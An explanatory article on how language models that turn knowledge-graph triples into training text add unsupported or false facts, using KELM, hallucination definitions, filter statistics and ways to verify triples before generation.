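# Fabricated facts in training text generated from knowledge-graph triples: how they arise, whether trained models inherit them, and how to filter them

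## Triples, generated text and fabricated facts

Developers use language models to turn the terse entries of factual databases into fluent sentences. They then train other language models on these sentences, or give those models the sentences to consult. The model that writes the sentences sometimes adds statements that the database does not contain. Some of these additions are false, and a model trained on the text may learn them.

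A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. *PretrainRL* (2026) gives the example of "Paris is the capital of France", which becomes (Paris, capital of, France). Subjects and objects are the nodes of the graph and relations are the links between them, so a program can follow the links from one fact to the next. Wikidata is the largest open knowledge graph, according to its operators. It has around 119 million entries and around 24,000 volunteer editors (heise online, *Wikidata, world's largest structured knowledge DB, offers MCP access*). Specialists also build their own knowledge graphs. In *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models*, Klila, Bannour Souihi and colleagues (2026) assembled one with 3.4 million medical concepts and 34.2 million relations from vocabularies that the US National Library of Medicine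 maintains.

Interpreting a triple takes outside knowledge. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata Embedding Project Glossary* (2025) gives the example "Berlin – capital – Germany", and anyone who knows some geography can tell which is the city. Medical triples are harder to interpret. Klila and colleagues print the triple (autoimmune opsoclonus myoclonus, cause of, autoimmune diseases) with the rendering "Autoimmune diseases cause of Autoimmune opsoclonus myoclonus", which reverses cause and effect. The correct reading depends on a convention of the source database and cannot be determined from the three strings alone.

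Verbalisation means turning one or more triples into sentences. One method uses templates, where someone writes a pattern such as "[subject] was born on [object]" for every relation and a program fills in the blanks. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, identifies this manual work as the drawback. Wikidata, for example, has about 1,500 relations, and each would need its own pattern. A language model can verbalise any relation without a pattern and can combine several triples into one readable sentence. A language model used this way is called the generator, and a model later trained on its output is called the downstream model.

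### Why write sentences at all

Pretraining is the first and largest phase of model training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word or, in older models such as BERT and T5, to fill in masked words. Continued pretraining resumes this process on new text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, often questions with their answers, usually to fit it for a task. Knowledge injection is continued pretraining or fine-tuning meant to add particular facts, although *From Style to Facts* (2025) reports that developers generally think fine-tuning is better suited to teaching tasks than to adding new facts.

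Language models can train on triples without anyone first verbalising them as sentences. *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) describes models trained directly on 46 million Wikidata triples. Each triple was a string with the labels "Subject", "Relation" and "Object", and the model had to supply the object. The usual argument for verbalising triples is that language models already train on sentences, so the verbalised facts can be added to the rest of the training text without changing the model.

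The direct comparisons support that case only in part. Agarwal, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*, turned the whole of English Wikidata into sentences, producing the KELM corpus. They tested both triples and sentences with REALM, a model that looks up documents before it answers. With Wikipedia alone, REALM answered 38.8% of a set of real Google queries correctly. Adding the raw triples to Wikipedia raised this to 40.3%, and adding the sentences instead raised it to 41.5%. Without Wikipedia, sentences did slightly better than triples on the Google queries and slightly worse on a second question set. The researchers attribute this difference to the model becoming biased towards prose when Wikipedia is included.

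Moiseev, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *SKILL*, then trained versions of T5 on either the raw triples or the KELM sentences, each mixed half and half with ordinary web text, and fine-tuned them to answer questions without looking anything up. The largest model scored 47.3% after training on triples and 45.9% after training on sentences on one test, and 32.7% and 32.6% on another. A smaller model did better with sentences on some tests. They conclude that triples work about as well as sentences and scale more easily, and add that turning triples into sentences loses information, since not every triple yields a valid sentence. Fine-tuning all the models on questions before testing may have evened out differences caused by format.

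A better argument for sentences is variety. A triple has one form, while a generator can phrase the same fact in dozens of ways, and models seem to need that variety. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) reports an experiment with facts about companies in which accuracy rose as the model was trained on more paraphrases of each fact and began to level off at around three. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) applies the idea to questions built from the triples of DBpedia, another public knowledge graph, with up to ten paraphrases for each. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) uses 200 to 300 short documents per entity in each language, including blog posts, news items, advertisements and forum replies.

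Generating more varied text from the same triples gives the generator more chances to make errors. Some formats make errors more likely because they require additional content. For example, a forum reply that mentions a man's date of birth has to contain something besides the date.

### Additions, omissions and the Albanian actor

Agarwal and colleagues give an example from an early stage of their generator. The input contained only Neff Maiava's dates of birth and death, 1 May 1924 and 21 April 2018. The generated text had both dates right but added that he "was an Albanian actor". Maiava was an American Samoan professional wrestler, well known in Hawaii in the 1950s and 1960s.

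Sets make it possible to say exactly what went wrong. Let T be the set of input triples and TC the set of triples that the text expresses. Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber (2024), in *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction*, define hallucinations as TC minus T, that is, everything in the text that is not in the input. These are the additions. The reverse difference, T minus TC, gives the omissions: input triples that the text leaves out. For Maiava,

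- T = {(Maiava, date of birth, 1 May 1924), (Maiava, date of death, 21 April 2018)}
- TC = T together with {(Maiava, nationality, Albanian), (Maiava, occupation, actor)}
- TC minus T = {(Maiava, nationality, Albanian), (Maiava, occupation, actor)}
- T minus TC = the empty set

A test of whether the sentence covers its input would therefore give it full marks.

The subtraction takes some judgment. T has to include everything the generator received. Moiseev and colleagues show the triple (Pulp Fiction, award received, Palme d'Or) beside the KELM sentence "Quentin Tarantino won the Palme d'Or in 1994 for Pulp Fiction", and whether Tarantino and 1994 count as additions depends on which other triples went into that sentence. It is sensible for T to include whatever follows from the input as well. If the input has Y as X's child and Z as Y's child, a sentence that calls Z the grandchild of X states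 a triple that was not in the input but is guaranteed by it. Near-synonyms are the hardest to classify. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, found generators writing "plays for" where the relation was "club", and "county seat" where it was "largest city". Calling a place the county seat is plainly a different claim from calling it the largest city, but "plays for" could pass for a paraphrase of "club" unless the man is known to be the club's manager. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, holds that researchers are still unclear about how to classify such errors and proposes a synthesis grounded in logic.

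A statement that the input does not support may contradict the input or only add information to it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses the standard terms, which are intrinsic hallucination for a contradiction and extrinsic hallucination for an unsupported elaboration. "Albanian actor" is an unsupported elaboration because the input contains only two dates, which don't rule it out. If the input had included Maiava's nationality, "Albanian" would have contradicted it.

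Set subtraction alone cannot make this distinction. A contradiction normally appears in both differences, with the wrong triple among the additions and the right one among the omissions. But a sentence that replaces "wrestler" with "actor" produces the same pattern, and a person can be both. Identifying a contradiction therefore requires knowing which relations allow only one value, such as date of birth.

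A fabricated fact is a statement that the input triples do not support and that is also false. A statement can meet only one of these conditions, since it may be unsupported but true, or false but supported by an incorrect triple.

A sentence can add a true detail that is missing from its triples. Agarwal and colleagues print a second pair about Maiava, from their generator's training data. The triples give his dates and his occupation, professional wrestler. The sentence, taken from Wikipedia, calls him an American Samoan professional wrestler, which is correct, although the triples don't include "American Samoan".

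Generated text that contradicts its source triple can still be true. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave generators false triples, including one that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. One model, Llama 4 Scout, wrote the real year, 1620, despite an instruction to preserve all values exactly. Such corrections were uncommon. Across nine models, false input lowered the average score for faithfulness to the triples by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5.

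A faithful sentence can also be false, because its triple is wrong. In July 2018 Apple's assistant Siri said that the comics writer Stan Lee had died on 2 July, when he was still alive. Gizmodo traced the answer to a Wikidata user who had added a date of death to Lee's entry. If T is (Stan Lee, date of death, 2 July 2018), both differences are empty, and the sentence accurately verbalises an error already in the graph. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (2026) points out that a sentence a model produces from a triple "does not independently corroborate the triple", however natural it sounds.

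| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| The triples support it | Maiava was born on 1 May 1924 | Stan Lee died on 2 July 2018 |
| The triples do not support it | Maiava was American Samoan; the Battle of White Mountain took place in 1620 | Maiava was an Albanian actor |

Only the bottom right cell holds fabricated facts. Writers use "hallucination" for different cells. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) criticizes this inconsistency and argues that anyone using the term should first name the reference used to judge what is true. For example, "American Samoan" is a hallucination when checked against the triples but not when checked against the real world.

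Most published error counts measure errors against the triples. Priyanka and colleagues checked by hand what two generators wrote from the same 110 small graphs. The older one, a fine-tuned T5, contradicted the graph or garbled a name or value in 10 outputs, added unsupported content in 3 and left out a triple in 11. The newer one, Nemotron-3-Ultra, prompted with a few examples, added unsupported content in 9 outputs, left out a triple in 1 and never contradicted the graph. So nearly all of the newer model's errors were unsupported additions, as in the Maiava example. The counts don't show how many of the nine additions were false, because the annotators compared the sentences with the graphs and had no reason to look up the facts.

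### What it means to carry an error forward

How much a fabricated fact matters depends on how the generated text is used. The text has three main uses, and an error spreads differently in each.

In one, the text becomes a store of documents that a model looks up when someone asks a question. Agarwal and colleagues grouped their sentences into 5.7 million such documents for REALM. In October 2025, Wikimedia Deutschland launched a similar project, a searchable version of Wikidata for AI developers, announced in *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025). Slides about the project, hosted by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), show the entry for the writer Maya Angelou as a one-line description followed by a list: place of birth, St. Louis; spouse, Paul du Feu. A list like that leaves little room for invention. When the documents contain freely written sentences, the model can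 pass on an error by retrieving the document about Maiava and repeating that he was an actor. An editor can find the mistake in the document and delete it.

The text and its triples can also be used together as matched pairs. Developers can train a model to extract facts by giving it sentences labeled with the triples it should find, or train a new generator on the same pairs in reverse. Both kinds of model inherit mismatches between the text and the triples. Rogulsky and colleagues imagine a generator that receives (Ted, lives in, New York) and writes that Ted lives in New York, "which has a population of 8.4 million inhabitants". An extractor trained on this pair learns to ignore statements about population, because the label omits the population figure, whether or not that figure is correct. A generator trained on the pair learns to add facts that are not in its input, and true additions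 such as "American Samoan" teach that habit as well as false ones would.

The remaining use is knowledge injection, where the downstream model is supposed to absorb the facts. Klila and colleagues turned their medical graph into about 100 million words of text and continued the pretraining of two BERT models on it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a variant that starts from a small set of documents. A language model lists the people, places and things in them and writes text about how they relate to one another, which is then used in a second round of pretraining. If the downstream model inherits an error, it may answer a question about Maiava, without a source document, by saying that he was an Albanian actor, or it may reason from that as a premise. Deleting the sentence from the training text afterwards does not remove the error from the model's weights. The truth of an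 addition therefore matters a great deal. "American Samoan" is a defect in a matched pair, but it is slightly useful to a model that is meant to learn about Maiava. Such a model should not learn the false date of Stan Lee's death, even though it makes a flawless matched pair.

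## KELM: all of Wikidata turned into text

Agarwal and colleagues at Google set out in 2020 to verbalise English Wikidata. They knew of no earlier attempt to do this for a full knowledge graph. They used their generator, TEKGEN ("Text from KG Generator"), to write KELM, about 18 million sentences from about 45 million triples. The release that Moiseev and colleagues later used for SKILL is smaller, with 15.6 million sentences and 35.7 million triples.

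The main obstacle was limited training data. WebNLG, a standard benchmark, pairs small groups of DBpedia triples with sentences that people wrote to match them. The Google team counted about 600 entities and 20 relations in WebNLG, compared with 6 million entities and 1,500 relations in Wikidata. If the generator were trained only on WebNLG, most of the Wikidata relations it had to write about would be missing from its training data.

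### Pairing triples with Wikipedia sentences

The team therefore made its own training pairs by matching names. For each Wikidata entity, a program went through the opening section of the entity's Wikipedia article and paired each sentence with any triple whose object it mentioned under a known name. If the sentence didn't name the subject, the program replaced the first personal pronoun with the subject's name. It didn't check whether the sentence expressed the triple's relation, because a relation can be worded in too many ways. Using only the opening section of the entity's own article was supposed to make up for the missing check. For example, if a sentence there mentions the city that Wikidata lists as a person's birthplace, it is probably about the person's birth.

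This matched 16 million triples, about 35% of the total, to 8 million sentences. Only 663 of the 1,522 relations had any match.

The matching checks that each triple's object appears in the sentence, but not that the triples cover everything else the sentence says. One of the printed pairs has a single triple as input, (blue whale, parent taxon, Balaenoptera), which matched because the Wikipedia sentence includes the Latin name *Balaenoptera musculus*. The sentence also calls the blue whale a marine mammal and places it in the suborder Mysticeti, and neither fact is in the input.

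Dates also matched loosely, since only the year had to agree if a sentence gave only a year. The triples for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign include its end date, 6 November 2012, but the Wikipedia sentence has only "2012". The country triple probably matched because the sentence calls Obama "President of the United States". This pair therefore trains a generator to leave out the full end date and to add that Obama was the 44th president, which is not in the triples.

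### Why the loose pairs taught invention

The team fine-tuned T5-large, a model with about 770 million parameters, on these pairs for 5,000 steps. Training rewarded the model for reproducing the Wikipedia sentence, including parts missing from its input. The model could get those parts right only by guessing what the sentence probably contained.

Biographies show the effect most clearly. Wikipedia usually gives a person's dates of birth and death and occupation in one sentence, so the model learned to produce all three. When the input had no occupation, the model added one anyway, as when it described the wrestler as an Albanian actor. Agarwal and colleagues describe the choice of occupation as random, but the model learned the habit of including one from Wikipedia. This suggests looking for more errors wherever the input lacks a detail that Wikipedia usually gives.

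To correct this, they fine-tuned the model on WebNLG for another 500 steps. WebNLG's sentences contain exactly the facts in their triples, so adding an occupation that isn't in the triples always counts as an error during training. The sentences also differ in structure from Wikipedia's, which helps break the pattern that leads the model to add an occupation.

Human ratings fit this explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well the text captured its triples, T5 trained only on the Wikipedia pairs scored 2.73, T5 trained only on WebNLG scored 3.97, and TEKGEN, which was trained on both, scored 4.36. The 2.73 comes from a single rater, because the team stopped collecting ratings for that model after seeing how low the scores were.

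The loose pairs did harm, but they also gave the generator natural wording for relations that WebNLG lacks. The WebNLG-only model, working from one triple at a time, wrote "10x10 Photobooks was started in 00 2012", where TEKGEN wrote that the organisation was "founded in 2012". The ratings don't measure how much invention the WebNLG steps removed, because a rating also drops when a sentence leaves something out. Nobody counted invented statements before and after those steps.

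### Grouping and sampling

The team had trained TEKGEN on groups of triples and expected it to fabricate more facts if given one triple at a time. Unlike WebNLG, Wikidata does not come with ready-made groups, so the team wrote a program to form them. The program picked one of an entity's triples at random, then added the triple whose relation most often appeared in the same Wikipedia sentence as the relation just chosen. It repeated this step up to a maximum of five triples per group. Each triple went into only one group. The 45 million triples made 18 million groups, an average of 2.5 triples per group.

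Grouping reduces the number of inputs that lack an occupation, but it can't add facts missing from Wikidata itself. It also doesn't help with the 859 relations that never matched a Wikipedia sentence. Those relations have no record of appearing alongside others, so the published procedure puts each of their triples in a group by itself. The team was trying to avoid such single-triple inputs, and the generator had no Wikipedia examples for these relations. Agarwal and colleagues do not report how many sentences this affects.

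TEKGEN chose each word at random from the five most likely candidates, strongly favoring the most likely one. It made one pass over the graph and wrote one sentence per group.

### A filter that removed one sentence in a hundred

The last step was to filter the sentences with a BERT model. The model read a group of triples beside a sentence and scored, from 0 to 1, whether the sentence captured all of the triples and added nothing. The team trained it on output from systems in a WebNLG competition, which people had rated for meaning, and added the human-written reference sentences with the top score. This made 2,706 examples. On the tenth held back for testing, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the human scores.

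A correlation of 0.73 is respectable for so little data, but it was measured on WebNLG sentences. The team did not report how well the scorer did on sentences generated from Wikidata, which has a far wider range of relations. Some of the correlation may also come from how easy it is to tell the human-written references from machine output. Because one score covers both omissions and additions, the correlation doesn't show whether the scorer could spot an invented occupation in an otherwise perfect sentence.

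In any case the filter had little to do. The team discarded only the lowest-scoring 1%, or roughly 180,000 sentences out of 18 million.

### What 4.36 out of 5 leaves out

The score of 4.36 comes from a random sample of 200 groups of triples. Two of eight volunteers, all linguists or people who work on language technology, rated each sentence, and the team averaged their scores. A 5 meant that the sentence fully captured the meaning "with no hallucination". The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.56, so the raters often disagreed.

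A corpus can have an average score near the top of the scale and still contain flawed sentences. We can calculate the minimum share of flawed sentences from the average and the standard deviation, which the team reported as 0.87. Let d be the number of points a sentence loses from a perfect 5.

- The average of d is 5 − 4.36 = 0.64.
- The average of d² is 0.87² + 0.64², or about 1.17.
- By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the share of ratings with any loss at all is at least 0.64² ÷ 1.17, or about 35%.

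So around 70 of the 200 sentences, and possibly many more, lost marks from at least one rater. The filter, remember, removed 1%.

This 35% may include faults other than fabrication. A sentence could lose a point for an omission, a misleading paraphrase or an addition, and an addition could be true. The published figures don't separate these cases, so the rate of fabricated facts in KELM is unknown and could be a few percent or much higher.

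A yes-or-no question is more informative. For *WDV*, Amaral, Rodrigues and Simperl (2022) used a smaller T5, trained only on WebNLG, to turn single Wikidata triples from 20 subject areas into sentences. At least five crowd workers judged each of about 1,400 sentences on whether it conveyed the same information as its triple. The majority said yes for almost 93%. The researchers then examined the 78 sentences for which the majority said no. Of these, 38% were fine and the workers had misunderstood them. In 11.5%, about nine sentences, the model had swapped subject and object, added information or switched to German. One faulty sentence described the Roman emperor Decius as a child of Hostilian, who was in fact Decius's son.

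Nine in 1,400 is a low rate, which gives some support to the view that training on exact pairs keeps a generator close to its input. The result doesn't apply to KELM, whose generator was trained for ten times as many steps on the loose pairs as on the exact ones. The workers may also have approved sentences that conveyed the triple but added other information.

### Tests with REALM

The KELM experiments trained REALM to fill in masked words in news articles. KELM was only part of the corpus from which REALM retrieved text, both during this training and when answering questions. REALM was therefore not trained to predict KELM's sentences, although the corpus's full name, "Corpus for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training", suggests that it was.

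The team tried five versions of the library. Natural Questions is the set of real Google queries mentioned earlier, and WebQuestions is a set of questions taken from Google's search suggestions. Google-RE and T-REx are parts of LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank statements. Google-RE covers people's birth dates, birthplaces and places of death. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

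| What REALM could look up | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | Google-RE | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 38.84 | 40.80 | 67.36 | 68.18 |
| Raw triples only | 21.14 | 42.54 | 63.03 | 58.43 |
| KELM only | 22.58 | 41.19 | 62.81 | 57.76 |
| Wikipedia and raw triples | 40.28 | 42.91 | 76.32 | 68.80 |
| Wikipedia and KELM | 41.47 | 43.90 | 80.30 | 69.13 |

Adding KELM to Wikipedia improved results on every test, most of all on Google-RE. Much of that gain came from questions about dates of birth, where the score rose from 49% to 77%. The gain on Natural Questions is less certain because it depends on which baseline is used. The REALM paper reported a score of 40.40 with Wikipedia alone, but the Google team's rerun reached only 38.84. The gain is 2.6 points over the rerun and about 1 point over the published score.

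On the LAMA statements too, raw triples did about as well as KELM when either replaced Wikipedia. When each was used alongside Wikipedia, KELM's sentences did better, but the triples still produced 55% to 69% of KELM's improvement on these four tests. So most of the benefit came from the facts in Wikidata, and a smaller part came from writing them as sentences.

Outside researchers found an even smaller difference. Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Open Domain Question Answering with A Unified Knowledge Interface*, gave a different question-answering system Wikipedia plus one version of the Wikidata facts. On WebQuestions, the system scored 51.4% with raw triples, 51.5% with KELM and 52.0% with sentences from the researchers' own generator. On their development questions, it scored higher with their sentences than with triples when they included all of Wikidata (55.4% to 54.3%), but lower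 when they included only the parts relevant to the questions (55.7% to 57.1%).

Ma and colleagues also took groups of triples that contained the answer to a question and checked whether the generated text still contained it. It did in 97.8% of cases with the KELM generator and in 99.6% with their own. This check is useful for finding omissions, but it would not detect added facts, such as an invented occupation.

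### The claim of improved factual accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues list "improved factual accuracy and reduced toxicity in the resulting language model" among the advantages of their approach. In *KELM*, Google's announcement of the corpus, Shakeri and Agarwal (2021) argue that a model should benefit from incorporating knowledge graphs because these usually draw on trusted sources, and filters and human editors remove incorrect and inappropriate content. Toward the end of the announcement, they make the weaker claim that such corpora "can potentially reduce toxicity and improve factuality".

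The team published no toxicity test. The table above is evidence of factual accuracy, but the tests behind it cover only the kinds of facts that the triples supply. Suppose a KELM sentence has the right date of birth and an invented occupation. If REALM finds the sentence and answers a question about the date correctly, its score goes up. The invented occupation doesn't lower the score unless a test question is about it.

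LAMA contains a few such questions. The team looked through REALM's errors and mentions one where the expected answer for Konstantin Mereschkowski's career was "biologist" and REALM's answer was "botanist". They argue, reasonably, that both should count as correct. But they were looking for flaws in LAMA and did not trace wrong answers back to KELM sentences. This would have been fairly easy, because REALM's retrieved documents can be inspected. They could have collected sentences with invented occupations, queried REALM about those people and counted how often its answers repeated the invention. Neither they nor Ma and colleagues ran such a test.

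The argument about trusted sources has the same gap, because editors check Wikidata's triples but not the 18 million sentences generated from them. KELM inherits any reliability Wikidata has only where the generator kept to its input, and the ratings don't establish that it did so for at least a third of the sample. The experiments do support the claim that REALM answers more questions correctly when it can look up Wikidata's facts, but it is unknown whether it also gives more false answers on other matters.

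### KELM as training text

In SKILL, Moiseev and colleagues trained T5 on the KELM sentences themselves. They found that triples worked about as well, and this held up on WikiHop, a test with questions made from Wikidata triples. The largest model scored 24.8% before the extra training, 26.3% after training on KELM sentences and 27.7% after training on triples. The sentences' lower score wasn't due to less training, since the two smaller models went through the KELM corpus about 16 times and through the triples about 7 times.

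The experiment largely avoided training T5 to predict the inventions in KELM, so its results don't show that they are harmless. Moiseev and colleagues masked only names and values that matched the subject or object of an input triple, and T5 had to fill them in. In the sentence about *Pulp Fiction*, for example, it had to fill in "Palme d'Or". An invented occupation matches no triple, so the model would see it as context but never have to predict it. In ordinary next-word training, a model has to predict every word, including the false ones, so we can learn little from SKILL about how KELM would affect a model trained that way.

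The matching step produced one more sign of noise. In about 245,000 sentences, or 1.6% of the corpus, the program could not find any of the entities from the input triples, though some of these sentences may just use a different form of a name.

KELM has also been used to train other generators. In *Mind the Labels*, Kasner, Konstas and Dušek (2022) fine-tuned BART, a model similar to T5, on 11 million KELM examples and tested it on single triples with relations it had not seen. They compared it with a BART trained on a few thousand human-written sentences. On an entailment check against human-written references, the KELM version averaged 90.8% and the other 91.9%. Unsupported elaborations would probably show up as sentences that neither followed from the reference nor contradicted it, and the probability of this was 5.3% for the KELM version and 4.7% for the other. The two differed more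 clearly in style. Among 100 outputs from each, reviewers marked 23 of the KELM version's as too literal and 11 of the other's. An example is "The first air date of Vietnam Television was 1970-09-07". Training on KELM therefore did not lead to obvious fabrication, at least on short inputs, but it worked no better than training on a few thousand human-written sentences.

Anyone repeating such experiments should check which file they have. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Corpus for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training (KELM)* describes a generated corpus of 18 million sentences, but the dataset itself has 7.96 million examples, each with a "corresponding Wikipedia sentence". These are evidently the loosely matched pairs that led TEKGEN to fabricate facts when it was trained on them. *TekGen* (2020), which describes the same pairs, warns against using them as a gold standard for evaluation.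 A developer who mistakes them for KELM and trains a generator on them will repeat the step that led to a rating of 2.73.

Some later projects used Wikidata's facts without a text generator. *Knowledge Prompts* (dos Santos, Dong and colleagues, 2022), another Google project that shared a researcher with KELM, used KELM's 45 million prepared triples but not its sentences. The project trained a small set of numbers for each of 1.1 million entities, which T5 receives along with a question about that entity. On a test of questions about entities, this raised the smallest T5's score from 23.6% to 30.8%, while a model more than ten times its size scored 26.7% without these numbers.

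Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, put all of Wikidata into an open training corpus of two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), in about 300 languages. They call KELM the largest earlier effort of this kind. Their text joins the labels of each triple, as in "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary". It reads badly and repeats any mistake in Wikidata, but it was made without a generator that could add claims to the triples. Langlais and colleagues trained two models on the corpus and tested them on grammar and commonsense reasoning, not on recall of facts, so their results don't show how much a model learns from text in this form.

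## Preparing the triples and instructing the generator

A faithful generator repeats the graph's mistakes, as in the sentence about Stan Lee's death. Comparing the text with its triples can't reveal these mistakes, so the developer has to look for them before generating anything.

### Errors in the graph

Some triples are true when entered but become false later. The triple (Germany, head of government, Angela Merkel) was correct until December 2021. Wikidata lets editors attach start and end dates to a statement, but a program that reduces the statement to subject, relation and object drops them. Nothing in the generator's input then indicates the tense, so it may write that Merkel is the head of government, which is false. Developers can avoid this by passing the dates to the generator or by leaving out statements that have ended.

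Checking a random sample of the triples a project will use is a better way to estimate their error rate than relying on an overall figure for a human-edited graph. Most projects use only part of the graph, and editors give some parts far more attention than others. If 6 of 300 sampled triples are wrong, the error rate is about 2% and probably lies between 1% and 4%.

Other triples are accurate but hard to put into words. *InvertiTune* (Faez, Tahaei and colleagues, 2025) removes several kinds from Wikidata before generating text, including web addresses, identification numbers and entries that have a code instead of a name. One example is (teacher, category for eponymous categories, Q59576065), which a generator could only copy or guess at. *InvertiTune* also drops a relation whenever the subject has more than one value for it, so that later questions have a single answer. That rule is unsuitable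 for knowledge injection because it would, for example, remove the triples naming a person's children if the person has more than one.

Language models can also write the graph itself. In *Generating Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs from Large Language Models*, Parović, Li and Du (2025) asked two models for facts about books and landmarks without giving them any documents. The model first lists 20 pairs for each relation, such as authors with their books, and fills in the other details of each book. It then repeatedly names ten more books for each pair and fills in their details. After the first round, Llama 3.1 had named 309 entities for the book graph, and for most types of entity over 80% of the names matched Wikidata. After the fourth round it had named 26,466, and 52% matched. The later rounds move past famous books to ones the model knows less about.

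The match rate overstates the errors because a fact matches only if both graphs use the same name. Parović and colleagues hand-checked 180 unmatched facts from Llama's last round on books and found that 77 were wrong, 65 were correct but worded differently, and 38 were correct but missing from Wikidata. Among books that Wikidata lists, 59% of Llama's facts matched. If the unmatched facts about these books were wrong at the same rate as in the sample, about 17% of all the facts about them were wrong. This estimate is rough because the sample included equal numbers of facts from six relations, and it leaves out books that Wikidata doesn't list, some of which Llama may have made up.

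Having the model check its own work helped. In Chain-of-Verification, the model drafts a list, writes questions to test each item, answers them separately and then revises the list. Without checking, only 52% of Llama's facts about books matched. But checking cut the graph to less than half its size, and each check took about 40 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for a draft.

### Verifying triples before using them

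A separate classifier can also look for false triples. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* describes GenVer, a system that first turns each triple into a sentence. To train its generator, GenVer collects Wikipedia sentences that mention the triple's subject or object and keeps the best one. It ranks them by whether they mention both, how long they are, how well their words match the relation's name, and how typical their wording is. A BERT classifier then takes each triple together with its generated sentence and scores the triple from 0 to 1.

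GenVer classified 88.6% to 91.5% of triples correctly on four test sets from Freebase, another knowledge graph. Without the generated sentence, the classifier scored 85.3% to 88.8%, and on one set the sentence added only 0.03 points.

The false triples in this test were probably easier to spot than real errors, because a program made them by swapping in random entities or relations. One of them lists a person, Bruce Cohen, as a film released in the United States. A wrong date of death, like the one given for Stan Lee, is much more plausible.

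Even a classifier with 90% accuracy can discard more true triples than false ones when most of the graph is correct. If 20 of every 1,000 triples are wrong and the classifier is right 90% of the time about both true and false triples, it will discard 18 false triples and 98 true ones.

- It rejects 18 of the 20 wrong triples.
- It also rejects 98 of the 980 correct ones.
- So 98 of its 116 rejections, or 84%, are mistakes.

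A project with far more triples than it needs can accept this loss. Other projects could use the scores to choose which triples a person should check.

A language model can also check the triples, and it does better when given related facts. *OMNIA* (Ieng, Sahri and colleagues, 2026) turned triples from a Wikidata-based dataset into sentences and had the model Mistral-7B judge them. Its F1 score, which falls when the model accepts false triples or rejects true ones, was 0.68 when Mistral saw only the sentence and 0.91 when it also saw similar facts from the graph. This method can catch a triple that doesn't fit the similar facts, but not an error that those facts share.

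Mistral's verdict could also change with the wording. It correctly rejected a triple that placed the pistachio in the plant family Theophrastaceae, but accepted the same claim when it was written as "A member of the Theophrastaceae is a pistachio tree". A cautious developer would therefore have the model judge both the original triple and the sentence.

### How many triples to give at once

KELM's program grouped triples whose relations often appear together in Wikipedia sentences. With a prompted generator, developers can choose groups of any size, and small and large groups lead to different errors.

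A single triple gives the generator very little to write about. When GenVer's generator received a triple saying that MC Hammer was nominated for a Grammy Award, it wrote that he "earned a Grammy Award for Album of the Year", turning the nomination into a win, and made up the category and ceremony. From a triple about where *Remember the Titans* was released, it wrote that the film "opened strongly". These additions may be due more to training than to the number of triples, because GenVer's generator, like TEKGEN's, learned from loosely matched Wikipedia sentences. The generator that Amaral and colleagues tested had learned from exactly matched pairs, and it made few errors on single triples.

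Single triples can also be ambiguous because different things can share a name. In Parović and colleagues' check, Llama correctly gave Terry Fallis as the author of *The High Road*, but the Wikidata entry with that title named Edna O'Brien. A generator that receives only the title and a genre may describe the wrong book. Adding the author to the group prevents this.

Large groups of triples make it easier for the generator to mix up facts about different things. Faez and colleagues build each group by starting from a person in Wikidata and following links for up to six steps. They stop at any of 50 entries, such as "male" and "left-handedness", whose links lead only to trivial facts. Their groups average 24 triples, and the largest has 244.

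One of their examples starts with Ladislaus I, an eleventh-century king of Hungary, and reaches the Virgin Mary through the cathedral where he is buried. In the group's 14 triples, Mary's language is Imperial Aramaic and Joseph's is Aramaic. The generator, DeepSeek-V3, wrote that Mary was fluent in Imperial Aramaic, "as was Joseph". It also described Mary as "the daughter of Joachim, born in Tzippori", which could mean that either Mary or Joachim was born there. In the triples, it is Joachim.

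The same text calls Ladislaus "a prominent historical figure". Biographies usually begin with what the person did, but none of the 14 triples mentions that he was a king, so the generator wrote something vague. TEKGEN filled the same kind of gap by making up an occupation. Vague filler does little harm, but some formats require specifics, such as a career in an obituary or an event in a news story.

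It therefore makes sense to decide which facts a format requires before grouping the triples. The developer can then add those facts about a subject to every group that covers it, even when the text is mainly about something else. If the graph doesn't have them, a different format is safer. The added facts are worth extra checking because they will appear in many documents.

### Telling the generator not to correct its input

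Ieng and colleagues, unusually, needed sentences that preserve false claims. Their system proposes new triples by recombining old ones. For instance, if two drugs share one fact, it generates triples that give each drug the other's remaining facts. Many of these triples are false, and a language model has to identify them. If the generator corrects a false triple while turning it into a sentence, the model judges a different claim.

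They compared two prompts on 500 of these triples, using Mistral-7B as the generator. With the plain prompt, "transform the following triple into a sentence", Mistral-7B changed the meaning of 38 triples, or about 8%. With the explicit prompt, which included "no matter if it is valid or not" and "Do not rephrase non-valid facts or use negative constructions", all 500 sentences kept the original meaning.

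The 8% probably understates the problem for false triples, because the sample also included true ones, which gave the model nothing to correct. The perfect score of zero failures in 500 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%, or more than 100,000 sentences in a corpus the size of KELM. The test also used one fairly small model and gave it one triple at a time.

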